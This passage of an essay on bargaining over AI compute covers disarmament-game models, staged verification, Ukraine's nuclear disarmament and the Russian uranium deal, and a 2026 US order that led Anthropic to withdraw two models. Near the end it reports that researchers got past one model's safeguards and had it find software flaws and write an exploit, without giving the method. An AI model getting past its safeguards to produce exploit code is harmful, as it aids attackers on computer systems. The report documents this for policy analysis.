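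If the government took over the data centre for a year, the natural measure of compensation would be the market rent of $2.2 billion, though the government might owe more. The US Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court decided in 1949 that the owner deserved compensation for lost customers as well as for the use of the plant. An AI company whose customers left during the idle year could make a similar argument.

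But the government might not need to take anything over. In 1942 it ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more useful mines. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that they were owed nothing because the government had never occupied or used the mines. In 2002 the court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require payment, although it suggested that judges should be especially sceptical of bans lasting more than a year. When deciding whether the government must pay, courts usually weigh the economic damage, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the kind of interference. Carrying the chips away would be riskier for the government, because the court ruled in a 2015 case about raisins that it must pay when it physically takes movable goods.

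The same idle year could cost the government over $2 billion or nothing, depending on whether it seizes the site or orders it to stop. That uncertainty would also affect a voluntary deal. An owner that thought it had an even chance of winning $2.2 billion in court would have reason to accept about $1.1 billion beforehand, or less after allowing for legal fees. No court could impose such a price between the United States and China, so each government would have to be offered something it preferred to keeping its chips running.

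## Disarmament games: giving up resources one step at a time

Two governments could each give up some of their chips in return for the other doing the same. But whichever goes first weakens itself for nothing if the other then keeps everything. Countries that disarm usually deal with this by moving in stages, so that neither is ever too exposed. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) presents a mathematical model of which outcomes this practice can reach.

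The model has two players, each with a list of strategies, and a table of their payoffs for every combination. The players take turns either permanently giving up one or more strategies or ending the disarmament. Once a player ends it, both choose at the same time from the strategies they have left.

### Keeping a way to hit back

Deng and Conitzer's first example is a prisoner's dilemma with an extra strategy called Painful. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

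| | Column: Cooperate | Column: Defect | Column: Painful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row: Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| Row: Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Row: Painful | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Without disarmament, both players defect, and each gets 1. A promise by one player alone doesn't help, because if Row binds itself to cooperate, Column still defects and Row gets 0.

Suppose Row gives up Defect. If disarmament ended there, Column would defect and Row would respond with Painful, because 0.5 is better than the 0 it would get by cooperating. Both would get 0.5. Column can do better by giving up Defect as well. Each player then has only Cooperate and Painful, and does better with Cooperate whatever the other chooses, so both cooperate and get 3. Row can work this out beforehand, so it gives up Defect first instead of settling for 1.

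The deal depends on Painful, even though nobody ever plays it. Without Painful, the table is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If Row gave up Defect there, it could only cooperate, so Column would keep Defect and collect 4. By the same logic, a government that stops its largest training runs first would want to keep some means of hurting a rival that continues its own, at least until the rival has stopped too.

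Deng and Conitzer prove that a sequence of removals can be part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing its own plan, if and only if the player about to move never has a security level above its final payoff. A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In the example, both security levels are 0.5 when the players give up Defect, well below their final payoffs of 3.

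### How hard the search is

If players can give up only whole strategies, deciding whether removals can lead to a given outcome is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for solving any one of them would yield one for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method. Deng and Conitzer show that their problem is NP-complete even with only three turns. With two turns it is easy, because each player must make all its removals in a single turn.

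This result is little cause for concern for diplomats, because it is about the worst cases among large tables. If two sides have a dozen options each, a computer could search all of the roughly 33 million positions they might reach. Checking a proposed schedule is even easier, since it only requires the two players' security levels at each turn.

### Giving up part of a strategy

Disarmament can work in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma if players take smaller steps. In a second version of the model, players remove mixed strategies, which choose randomly among the basic ones, by lowering the maximum probability with which they may play a strategy such as Defect. Deng and Conitzer suggest that this cap could also represent a limit on the share of resources a player devotes to some activity, which is easier to picture with chips.

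If both players defect as often as their caps allow, each gets 3 plus its own cap, minus three times the other's cap. With both caps at 1, each gets 3 + 1 − 3 = 1. Suppose Row lowers its cap to 0.5. Column would get 3 + 1 − 1.5 = 2.5 if it kept its cap at 1, which is less than the 3 it can expect from complete disarmament, so it lowers its cap too and the process continues. If Row had gone straight to 0, Column could have kept its cap at 1 and gotten 4.

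This works only if nobody knows which step is the last. A player who knew it was making the final reduction would gain by skipping it. Expecting this, the other player would skip the reduction before that, and so on back to the first. Deng and Conitzer's remedy is to give the disarmament a small chance of ending at random after each step. If that chance is 10%, each player can cut its cap to as little as 37% of the previous level without giving the other a reason to stop.

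Deng and Conitzer prove a folk theorem for gradual removal. For any feasible pair of payoffs above both players' security levels, some equilibrium gives each player at least that much. (A pair is feasible if some combination of strategies, possibly random, produces it.) The name "folk theorem" comes from a similar result for repeated games, which theorists knew before anyone published it. In those games, if players care enough about the future, any feasible payoffs above their security levels can arise in equilibrium. In a disarmament game the players play only once, and the gradual removals take the place of repetition. The schedule may need infinitely many steps to guarantee those payoffs in full, but a finite one can come as close as the players like.

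### Handing over chips in tranches

Real disarmament usually removes weapons, and removing one weapon rules out every plan that uses it. *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) builds this into the model. In its first example, each player has two resources, *x* and *y*. Using either one lowers the other player's payoff by 2, but *x* also gives its user 1, while *y* gives its user nothing. If both players use only *x*, each gets −1. They can reach 0 if the first player gives up *x*, the second gives up both resources, and the first then gives up *y*. Here *y* plays the role that Painful played before. If the players have only *x*, removing whole resources fails, because whoever goes first is left with no way to retaliate.

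Fractional removal works even then. This example uses the payoffs from *x*, but the chips and the schedule are invented. Countries A and B each have 100,000 AI chips. Every thousand chips in use give their owner a payoff of 1 and the rival a payoff of −2. The countries take turns destroying 40% of their remaining chips.

| Step | A's chips | B's chips | A's payoff if they stop here | B's payoff if they stop here |
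| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100,000 | 100,000 | −100 | −100 |
| A destroys 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 | −140 | −20 |
| B destroys 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | −60 | −60 |
| A destroys 24,000 | 36,000 | 60,000 | −84 | −12 |
| B destroys 24,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | −36 | −36 |

After ten tranches each, both countries have about 600 chips and payoffs close to 0. Giving up its first tranche lowers B's payoff from −20 to −60, so B agrees only because it expects A to move again. If B stops instead, A has lost 40 by going first. If A had destroyed everything at once, it would have lost 100, and B would certainly have stopped.

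A can't safely destroy more than half its chips in one step, because B could then end the process with a payoff above 0. If each thousand chips reduced the rival's payoff by 1.25 instead of 2, the limit would be a fifth. The steps have to be smaller when each side's chips do less harm to the other.

B's choice here depends on the coin toss too. With a 10% chance of ending after each tranche, B can expect about −14 if it makes its first reduction, which is better than the −20 it gets by stopping. With a 20% chance, it can expect only about −23, so it stops. A deal would have the same weakness if a change of government might well end it at any moment.

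Deng and Conitzer prove a folk theorem for fractional removal with any number of players, provided the target doesn't require any player to use a resource that harms that player. A version holds even if players make only threats they would want to carry out. For a given number of players, getting ten times closer to the target takes a fixed number of extra steps. Finding the schedule with the fewest steps is easy for two players but NP-complete for larger groups.

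The 2018 model assumes that the effects of different resources add up, although Deng and Conitzer say that their positive results hold under a much weaker assumption. The effects of chips may be far from additive, because training a leading model takes a large cluster. Suppose that a country with fewer than 50,000 chips can't train one and poses no threat. Once A went from 60,000 chips to 36,000, B could stop, keep its own 60,000 and get a payoff of 60. A would therefore refuse to take that step, much as Finland refused to give up its islands in 1939. The two countries could still reduce to 50,000 chips each, for a payoff of −50 instead of −100. But A could give up at most 25,000 chips in its first step, because after the original, larger step B would now rather stop at −20 than continue to −50.

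Even where a schedule exists, the players may not follow it, because there is always another equilibrium in which nobody gives up anything. Deng and Conitzer think it reasonable to expect players to choose a better equilibrium if they can identify one. The folk theorem also allows many outcomes, some far better for one side, so two governments could accept the method and still deadlock over the final ratio.

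Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for ways around that dispute. They study sets of promises not to take certain actions, where the promises leave every player at least as well off as in the original game, however the players would have played it. This requires assumptions, such as that people play two games with the same structure in the same way. Deciding whether such promises exist is also NP-complete, even if only one of two players makes them.

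### If the chips come back

In these models, each player sees what the other has given up, and neither can get anything back. Those two assumptions are the most open to doubt for an AI agreement. Deng and Conitzer leave imperfect observation and re-arming to future research.

A schedule for destroying chips in tranches would also have to limit chip purchases, or a country could replace the chips it destroyed. Such a schedule can't solve the problem of hidden copies of model weights, but it can remove the hardware that runs them.

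*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) examines re-arming in a variant of the board game Diplomacy, in which players earn welfare points by disbanding their armies. If they all wait until the last winter to disband, nobody has time to rebuild, but they collect points only in the final round. If they disband earlier, they collect more, but one player could rebuild its army and seize its neighbours' undefended territory. Peace then holds only if the other players can coordinate to punish the attacker. In an agreement between two powers, there may be no third party to help, so the victim would have to respond with whatever it had kept or could rebuild in time.

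Hidden chips become more dangerous as the declared stocks shrink. If countries A and B each declare 100,000 chips and B has another 20,000 in secret, B has 1.2 times as many as A. If they each cut their declared stock to 5,000 and B keeps its secret chips, B has five times as many. This is a good reason to stop the reductions well above zero, at a level that depends on how large a stock a country could hide.

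### Secrets that prove too much

A country could remove the doubt by opening all its sites to inspectors, but what the inspectors learned might help a rival attack it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, illustrate the problem with a dispute over territory. One country makes an offer to another, whose army may be strong or weak. To put numbers on their example, suppose the whole territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the second country would win with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. War is then worth 0.6 to a strong country and 0.2 to a weak one. If the first country thinks the second is less than two-thirds likely to be strong, its best offer is 0.2. A strong country rejects that and they fight, although both would have preferred a peaceful deal that gave the strong country, say, 0.7.

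In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, inspectors who verify the army's strength also discover its weak point. If they learned only its strength, the problem would disappear, because a strong country could let them in and everyone would conclude that a country that kept them out was weak. But if a surprise attack on the weak point would reduce the strong country's payoff by 0.15, an inspection followed by an offer of 0.6 would leave it with only 0.45, so it keeps the inspectors out and goes to war. A government with secret data centres faces a similar choice, since a rival could pick targets from a list that proves how much compute the government has.

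In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each player submits a device, such as a computer program, that reads the other side's device before acting. One part decides whether to disclose the private facts, and another decides how to act. The strong country's device would admit the inspectors only if the other country's device was committed to offering 0.7 and not exploiting the weak point. The strong country would then get 0.7 instead of 0.6, and the other country 0.3 instead of 0.2. If a player submits any device other than the agreed one, the others disclose nothing to that player and punish it.

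According to the folk theorem for these devices, the payoffs possible in equilibrium are the feasible ones that are also "interim individually rational". This means that each player, knowing its own secrets but not the others', expects at least as much as it could get if the others joined forces to punish it. Efficient outcomes can meet this condition even where Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that ordinary bargaining must sometimes fail. In the earlier example of their theorem, the deal needed an outside subsidy because a seller who needed 100 could pretend to need 150. If a device shows the seller's real accounts to a buyer already committed to a fair price, the seller can no longer pretend, and the deal doesn't need the subsidy.

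Each party must prove that the program it shows will control its actions, which is hard for a company and perhaps impossible for a government. The program might also reveal the secrets it is supposed to protect. A device that cooperates only with an exact copy of the agreed device would reject a harmless variant.

DiGiovanni and Clifton reduce the last problem by using programs that simulate one another. Each program usually cooperates only if the other does, but with a small probability it cooperates regardless, so that the simulations don't go on forever. A cheat can exploit this, but if the probability is 1%, cheating gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. They suggest that AI agents could protect the secrets by placing copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the devices allow. They say that neither human institutions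 nor the AI systems of the time had the transparency and ability to commit that the theorem requires.

Part of the box already exists in the form of trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that hide their data even from the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which program they are running. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose in *NDAI Agreements* that an inventor and an investor send AI agents to bargain inside one. The hardware releases the invention and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes everything if they don't.

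The protection has a limit, because a valuable enough secret makes it worthwhile to break the hardware. Stephenson and colleagues therefore split the secret among several providers. If *k* providers must collude to steal it, the chance of detecting each breach is *p*, and the penalty is *C*, their formula makes the secret safe up to a value of

*k* × *C* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] / (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With three providers, a 50% chance of detecting each breach and a penalty of $100 million, the limit is $2.1 billion. That might be enough to protect a data centre's accounts, but it is far below the $20 billion lead in the earlier example. A government that broke into the hardware might face no penalty, which would reduce the limit to zero. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists several kinds of attack that researchers have demonstrated on such hardware. The main versions come from the American companies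 Intel and AMD and the British company Arm, which would give a Chinese negotiator another reason to be wary.

### Disclosing one site at a time

A country can also give up secrets in stages. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a way for North Korea to commit to a full list of its nuclear sites without showing it to the United States. American negotiators had wanted such a list at the outset, but it would also have shown the United States what to target if the talks collapsed.

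The scheme uses a hash function, which turns any message into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the message or find two messages with the same fingerprint. North Korea would lay a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, over its map and record what was at each one. Nearly all the entries would record nothing. It would take a fingerprint of every entry, combine the fingerprints in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until only one remained. Its diplomats could bring that final fingerprint to the first meeting on a piece of paper.

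North Korea could later disclose any one site by handing over that entry and 18 other fingerprints, enough for the Americans to recompute the final number. The Americans would then know that the entry had been on the list from the beginning, but would learn nothing about any other site. Two AI powers could likewise commit to complete lists of their data centres and disclose one each time the other side destroyed a tranche of chips, so neither would need to reveal much more than it had already received in return.

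A country that chose the order of disclosure would start with its least sensitive sites, so the other side learns more if the choice is random. If 10 of 100 entries were false, inspecting 20 at random would expose at least one of them about 90% of the time. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how a country could do something similar without a treaty, by using public random numbers to decide which missile silos to show empty to satellites.

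Random inspections of listed sites can't find a data centre that its owner left off the list. If the Americans suspected a hidden site in North Korea, they could name its coordinates and ask for proof that the site was on the list. If it was listed, it would not need to be inspected early. If it wasn't, North Korea would have to admit inspectors to show that nothing forbidden was going on there. The Americans would still need their own intelligence to choose the coordinates.

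## Ukraine's warheads and Russia's uranium: weapons given up for payment

In the 1990s, Ukraine surrendered the nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union in return for reactor fuel, money and promises about its security. In the same decade, Russia agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled warheads. The United States helped to arrange both deals, and used an advance payment for the Russian uranium to get the Ukrainian deal started. The uranium sale finished as planned in 2013. A year later, Russia seized Crimea, despite having promised to respect Ukraine's borders.

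### What Ukraine held, and what it could use

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 nuclear warheads in silos on its territory, along with 44 bombers and their nuclear cruise missiles. Pifer (2011), in *The Trilateral Process*, counts about 1,900 strategic (long-range) warheads in all, more than Britain, France and China combined, and about 2,500 tactical (shorter-range) ones.

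Ukraine could not simply fire the missiles it had inherited. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, explains that Soviet engineers had built the missile force as a single system, with chains of command and underground cables that led to Moscow. The troops who ran the missiles in Ukraine joined the Ukrainian military in 1992, and Russia and Ukraine then both said that a launch needed orders from Moscow and from Ukraine's president. This gave Ukraine a veto, though American officials thought it might be able to work out how to launch alone. In autumn 1993 the Americans were surprised to learn that only Ukrainian soldiers were guarding the stored warheads, but the Russians had removed the firing devices as a precaution.

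Soon after independence, Ukrainian officials spent a day with the missile officers working out what keeping a nuclear force would involve. The warheads lasted 10 to 15 years at most, and many would expire by the end of the decade. Ukraine had no test site and no data from Soviet tests, and it would need a supply of tritium, a gas that strengthens the explosion but decays. The officials expected to spend billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, on a force that would damage relations with the West and might not help against Russian political pressure. The government never mentioned the review in public. Pifer suggests that it may have feared weakening its bargaining position. Fearon described this incentive to hide a poor outside option.

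### What Ukraine asked for and got

Ukraine wanted acceptable answers on four matters before it would give up the strategic warheads.

| Ukraine's demand | What it received |
| --- | --- |
| Security after disarming | Assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain |
| The value of the uranium in the warheads | Fuel rods for its nuclear power stations, plus relief from $400–520 million of energy debt to Russia |
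| Money to destroy missiles, silos and bombers | At least $175 million in American aid |
| A say in how the weapons were destroyed | Ukrainian monitors at the dismantling in Russia |

The debt relief was for the tactical warheads, which Ukraine had handed over by May 1992 without any agreed payment. Ukraine asked for compensation the following year. Russia already had those warheads, but it also wanted the strategic ones, and Ukraine would not close a deal on them until Russia paid for both.

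Presidents Leonid Kravchuk of Ukraine and Boris Yeltsin of Russia announced a settlement at Massandra in Crimea in September 1993, but it collapsed almost at once. Critics in Kyiv thought Kravchuk had given away too much, and the two governments disagreed about whether Ukraine had agreed to transfer "all" its nuclear weapons. The United States then joined the talks, and on 14 January 1994 President Bill Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement.

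Under the statement, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads within ten months, and over the same period Russia would send Ukraine fuel rods containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Russia's atomic energy ministry couldn't afford to start making the fuel, so the United States advanced it $60 million, to be deducted from later payments for Russian uranium.

The presidents made two further promises in private letters. Kravchuk promised to transfer every warhead by 1 June 1996, a date he wanted to keep secret from his parliament. Yeltsin promised compensation for the tactical warheads, a concession he wanted to hide from other former Soviet republics that might ask for the same. Secrecy made the concessions easier for both men to make, but such letters could cause serious trouble if a legislature or a rival seller discovered them.

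The exchange went well. The first 60 warheads left in March 1994, and Ukrainian officials confirmed in April that fuel was arriving. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt relief threatened to stop the final transfers, but the two governments resolved it and the last trains left on 31 May. After that, Ukraine had no warheads to withhold if Russia broke its other promises.

### Assurances and guarantees

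Those other promises were in the Budapest Memorandum, which the United States, Russia, Britain and Ukraine signed on 5 December 1994, when Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons. The three powers reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's independence and borders, not use or threaten force against it, and not coerce it economically. They would also seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. All four governments would consult if a question arose about these commitments.

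American officials insisted on calling these promises "assurances". They used "guarantee" for a deeper and possibly legally binding commitment, like the American promise to help defend NATO allies. An assurance was a political commitment, and the United States would not be obliged to fight if Russia broke it. Ukrainian and Russian each use one word for both, so the Americans stated for the negotiating record that the word meant "assurance" wherever it appeared in the Trilateral Statement, and the other two delegations confirmed this. Ukraine had proposed a treaty on security guarantees in July 1993, but the United States had refused because neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted a commitment that would need the Senate's consent.

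The assurances also contained little new, since American officials had assembled them from promises their government had already made to all European states or to all NPT members without nuclear weapons. Like the limits on Pacific bases that Japan obtained in 1922, they required Washington to give up almost nothing. But Japan could see whether anyone was building a base, while Ukraine could not test its assurances until a stronger Russia had a reason to break them.

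In February and March 2014, Russian troops took over Crimea and Russia annexed it. Ukraine asked for consultations under the memorandum that March, but the Russian foreign minister did not attend. Russia then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, and in February 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion. The Security Council clause didn't apply to an attack with conventional weapons, and Russia could have vetoed any action. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and later sent large quantities of arms, but the memorandum had not obliged them to do either. According to the UN's copy of the *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession to the Treaty* (1994), Ukraine registered it with the UN in October 2014, after the annexation of Crimea.

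### Was the price too low?

In 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons were the only reliable way for Ukraine to deter Russia, and that no other country would give it a meaningful guarantee. Clinton told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ in 2023 that he felt terrible about persuading Ukraine to disarm. Critics of the deal say Ukraine exchanged a permanent deterrent for some fuel, some debt relief and a document that did not stop Russia from seizing Crimea in 2014.

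Pifer replies that Ukraine never had a permanent deterrent to sell. He argues that its warheads were deteriorating, that the new state could not have afforded to replace them, and that keeping them might have made it a pariah. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* shows that he helped negotiate the deal he is defending. But the Ukrainian officials who studied the question in private had no American policy to defend, and they reached much the same conclusion. Budjeryn likewise finds that Ukraine was not trying to keep a deterrent when it claimed to own the weapons.

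Pifer is less convincing on the weapons' value. He argued in 2011 that they would have brought little security because few people in the 1990s saw a risk of a major clash with Russia. Few did, but Ukraine was giving the weapons up permanently, so their value also depended on later risks. Even if the force was too expensive to maintain for thirty years, it might still have been a deterrent for ten.

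Even if Pifer is right that Ukraine had poor alternatives to a deal, that only sets the lowest price it should have accepted. Ukraine could perhaps have held out for more money, because Washington badly wanted the deal. Washington hoped to have the NPT extended indefinitely in 1995, and Russia would not let START I, a treaty cutting U.S. and Russian strategic arsenals, take effect until Ukraine had joined the NPT. Ukraine seems less likely to have won a promise to defend it, since Washington had ruled out even a treaty on the subject.

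### Russia's uranium, paid for as it arrived

Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the uranium deal in the *New York Times* in October 1991. As Budjeryn recounts, Moscow was short of money and had nowhere to store, and no use for, the hundreds of tonnes of weapons-grade uranium that disarmament would release. Its reservation price was therefore low. The United States and Russia signed an agreement in February 1993 under which Russia would supply 10 tonnes a year for five years and 30 tonnes a year for the next fifteen. In *Decision Time for the HEU Deal*, Neff equates the total of 500 tonnes to about 25,000 weapons.

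Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations need less than 5%. Russian plants mixed each tonne of weapons-grade uranium with nearly thirty tonnes of much weaker uranium, and the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) bought the result and sold it to American power companies. Mixing made the uranium unusable in weapons but saleable as fuel, so fuel buyers paid most of the cost of disarmament. Reversing the process would have required an enrichment plant, and by then the uranium was in the United States.

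American monitors visited the Russian plants, where instruments on the pipes measured the uranium's flow and enrichment. Russia could also check that the Americans were using it for fuel. The monitors didn't watch the warheads being taken apart, because that would have revealed their design. They could confirm that Russia was destroying weapons-grade uranium, but not which warhead it had come from. That was enough for the United States as the buyer, because it wanted less of the material in the world.

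The price caused more trouble than the monitoring. It had two parts, one for the natural uranium that the fuel replaced and one for the work of enriching it (measured in separative work units). According to UxC, a firm that tracks the uranium market, a 1993 contract promised payment for the natural uranium only when USEC used or sold it, which later led to delivery problems. The two sides failed to agree on a price for the enrichment in October 1994, and the first shipment arrived in June 1995, a year late. In 1998 Congress provided up to $325 million to buy unsold natural uranium from two years of deliveries, according to the official chronology in *HEU Agreement*.

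A 1996 contract fixed the enrichment price at around $90 a unit, according to World Nuclear News' *US and Russia agree amendment to HEU deal*. Market prices then fell, and from 1999 USEC, by then a private company, pressed for a discounted price linked to the market, according to the Arms Control Association. Shipments stopped before the parties agreed in early 2002 to cut the price by around $20 a unit, Nuclear Engineering International reported. At about 5.5 million units a year, the cut was worth about $110 million annually. Linking the payment to the market ended the argument over whether a fixed price was fair, as a rental index might in a deal to idle a data centre. But it also made Russia's income depend on market prices.

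USEC's interests explain part of the quarrel. The US government was buying the uranium for security, but USEC, its purchasing agent, wanted cheap uranium and would have been happy for Russia to deliver less if the price was too high. A government that hired a cloud company to buy up a rival's chips could expect similar trouble.

### Everything at once, or a shipment at a time

The United States paid about $17 billion in total, or $34 million a tonne. At 30 tonnes a year, a month's deliveries were worth about $85 million. If the United States had taken a month's uranium without paying, it would have gained that sum but lost the rest of the programme. If Russia had stopped delivering, it would have lost about $1 billion a year. Each side could therefore judge the other's good faith by its next delivery or payment, and they could pause the programme during price disputes and resume it afterwards.

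Part of Ukraine's bargain worked the same way. Ukraine sent warheads and received fuel in batches, and both sides delivered. The assurances were different because Russia had to keep honoring them forever, whereas Ukraine finished its side of the deal in 1996. No schedule of shipments could have fully solved that problem, because the warheads would have expired even if Ukraine had sent them more slowly.

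It was also much easier for Russia to sell its uranium than for Ukraine to give up its warheads, because Russia kept thousands of warheads and plenty of uranium, and the sale hardly weakened it. The purchase shows that two former enemies can carry out a staged surrender over twenty years, but not that either would have surrendered something it needed.

### Paying a country not to build

Ukraine already had the weapons that other governments wanted removed. More often, governments offer a country trade, aid or political concessions in return for not building such weapons. In the chapter *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, Spaniel (2019) asks why the country wouldn't take the concessions and build the weapons anyway.

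This example simplifies Spaniel's model and uses invented numbers. Suppose nuclear weapons would let country B extract an extra 20 a year from its rival, A, starting the year after B builds them. Building them costs 60, and both countries value each year at 90% of the year before. The extra 20 a year is worth 180 today, so B would gain 120 by building.

A single payment can't stop B from building the weapons. If A hands over 130 today, B can keep the money, build them anyway and still gain the 120.

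Now suppose A offers *y* every year for as long as B doesn't build. B could take this year's payment and then build, but it would give up all the later ones, which are worth 9*y* today. It therefore prefers to keep the deal if 9*y* is at least 120, or *y* is at least 13.3. In general, if the weapons would bring in *g* a year and cost *k*, and the next year counts for *δ* of this one, the smallest payment that works is

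*y* = *g* − *k*(1 − *δ*)/*δ*.

A would pay up to 18 a year, because paying 18 a year starting now would cost it 180, the same as letting B build. Any payment between 13.3 and 18 leaves both better off, because they share the 60 that B would have spent on weapons. Both also have a reason to continue next year without a court or an outside guarantor, because B would build if A stopped paying, and A would stop paying if B built.

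This works only if building costs B between 18 and 180. Above 180, B won't build, so A need not pay. Below 18, the least B would accept is more than the most A would pay. Spaniel finds that A also pays nothing if the weapons would shift power so much that A would attack first, because B doesn't build if it knows this.

A higher building cost can therefore benefit the country that might build. If building costs 10, B demands at least 18.9 a year, A refuses, and B builds for a net gain of 170. If building costs 20, B will accept 17.8 a year, A will pay it, and the payments are worth 178 to B. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a post on a political science blog, gives the same reason a country might not want its nuclear option to become too cheap. An AI developer could likewise do better with an expensive route to a dangerous capability than with a cheap one,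 if the expense made it possible for others to pay it not to build.

### When the payments stop working

Spaniel (2016), in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, identifies two main reasons why countries build anyway. One is that B may expect to lose the ability to build. Once that happens, A has no reason to keep paying, whatever it promised, so B has good reason to build while it can. In the example, if this year is B's last chance to build, B gets one payment of 13.3 if it doesn't build and the same payment plus 120 if it does.

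Making a surrender permanent by removing the seller's ability to resume also removes its means of making the buyer pay. Ukraine kept a missile factory and uranium mines but, as Budjeryn notes, it lacked key parts of a full weapons programme. After 1996 it couldn't credibly threaten to rearm whenever it doubted Russia's promises. A seller in that position should take its payment before or during the surrender, or demand something the buyer can't later take back.

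The other reason is that A may not know how much building would cost B. Suppose A thinks 60 and 120 are equally likely. B would need 13.3 a year not to build if the cost is 60, and 6.7 a year if it is 120. Offering 13.3 ensures that B doesn't build, at a total cost to A of 133. Offering 6.7 costs A 67 in total if B's cost is 120, but if it is 60, B takes one payment and builds, which costs A 187. The lower offer costs A 127 on average, so A makes it and accepts an even chance that B will build.

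The simple model also assumes that A can see B building. If B can build in secret, it can collect payments while building, and the inspections needed to catch it may expose military secrets, as Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued.

### Warheads are not chips

Owners of AI chips will want far more compensation for giving them up than Russia wanted for its surplus uranium, because chips earn money every hour and usually work for whoever has them. A warhead in a silo earns nothing, and Ukraine's also needed a launch order from Moscow. A country that surrenders chips can also buy replacements, whereas Ukraine had nowhere to buy warheads.

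Chips also can't be blended down, as uranium can, into something safe that customers will still pay for, because the same chip can often train a dangerous model or run a harmless one. A buyer can either destroy the chip and lose its value, or leave it working and monitor how its owner uses it.

Model weights differ even more, because the seller can keep a copy. A single payment for deleting them would be as risky as a single payment to a country that could still build weapons. Regular payments for not running the model would make more sense, because the buyer could stop paying if the model reappeared. However, someone would have to be able to detect that it had.

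Idle chips suit regular payments better, but the owner's threat to restart them weakens as they age. After four or five years, the chips might be worth so little that the buyer would no longer mind if the owner restarted them, and Spaniel's first problem would return. To be paid for longer, the owner would need the right to replace old chips with new ones, which the buyer would probably be very reluctant to allow.

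## Companies and the US government: withdrawn models and proposed limits

Ukraine and Russia gave up warheads and uranium under agreements that gave them something in return. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic withdrew its two newest models because of a US government order that stayed in force for eighteen days. In the following months, AI companies and their employees proposed their own limits. Such limits make most sense for a company if its rivals accept them too.

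### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems. On 12 June the US government told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It also asked Amazon's cloud business to cut off all users in all regions, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic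 disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis, though a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The most likely legal basis is a 2018 law on export controls, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. That law lets the department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but those letters concerned particular customers, while this one covered every foreigner. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described it as the first known American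 use of export controls of this kind.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic's results are right, the government gained very little security by removing Fable 5, because an attacker could have used another model.

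The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's behavior. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Each side had an interest in its own version, but if the official's account is accurate, the government reacted both because it had lost trust in the company and because the model had a fault, so a better safeguard alone might not have ended the dispute.

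The methods for pricing an idle data centre don't work well here, because Anthropic could still use its chips to run older models such as Opus 4.8, which the order didn't affect. It lost the extra revenue Fable 5 would have brought in, some goodwill, and part of the time the model was ahead of its rivals. If a leading model keeps its lead for six months, eighteen days is a tenth of that.

Anthropic also gave up more than the government had asked for. The order concerned foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. With a reliable nationality check, Anthropic could have given up much less and still met the government's demand in full.

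### How access returned

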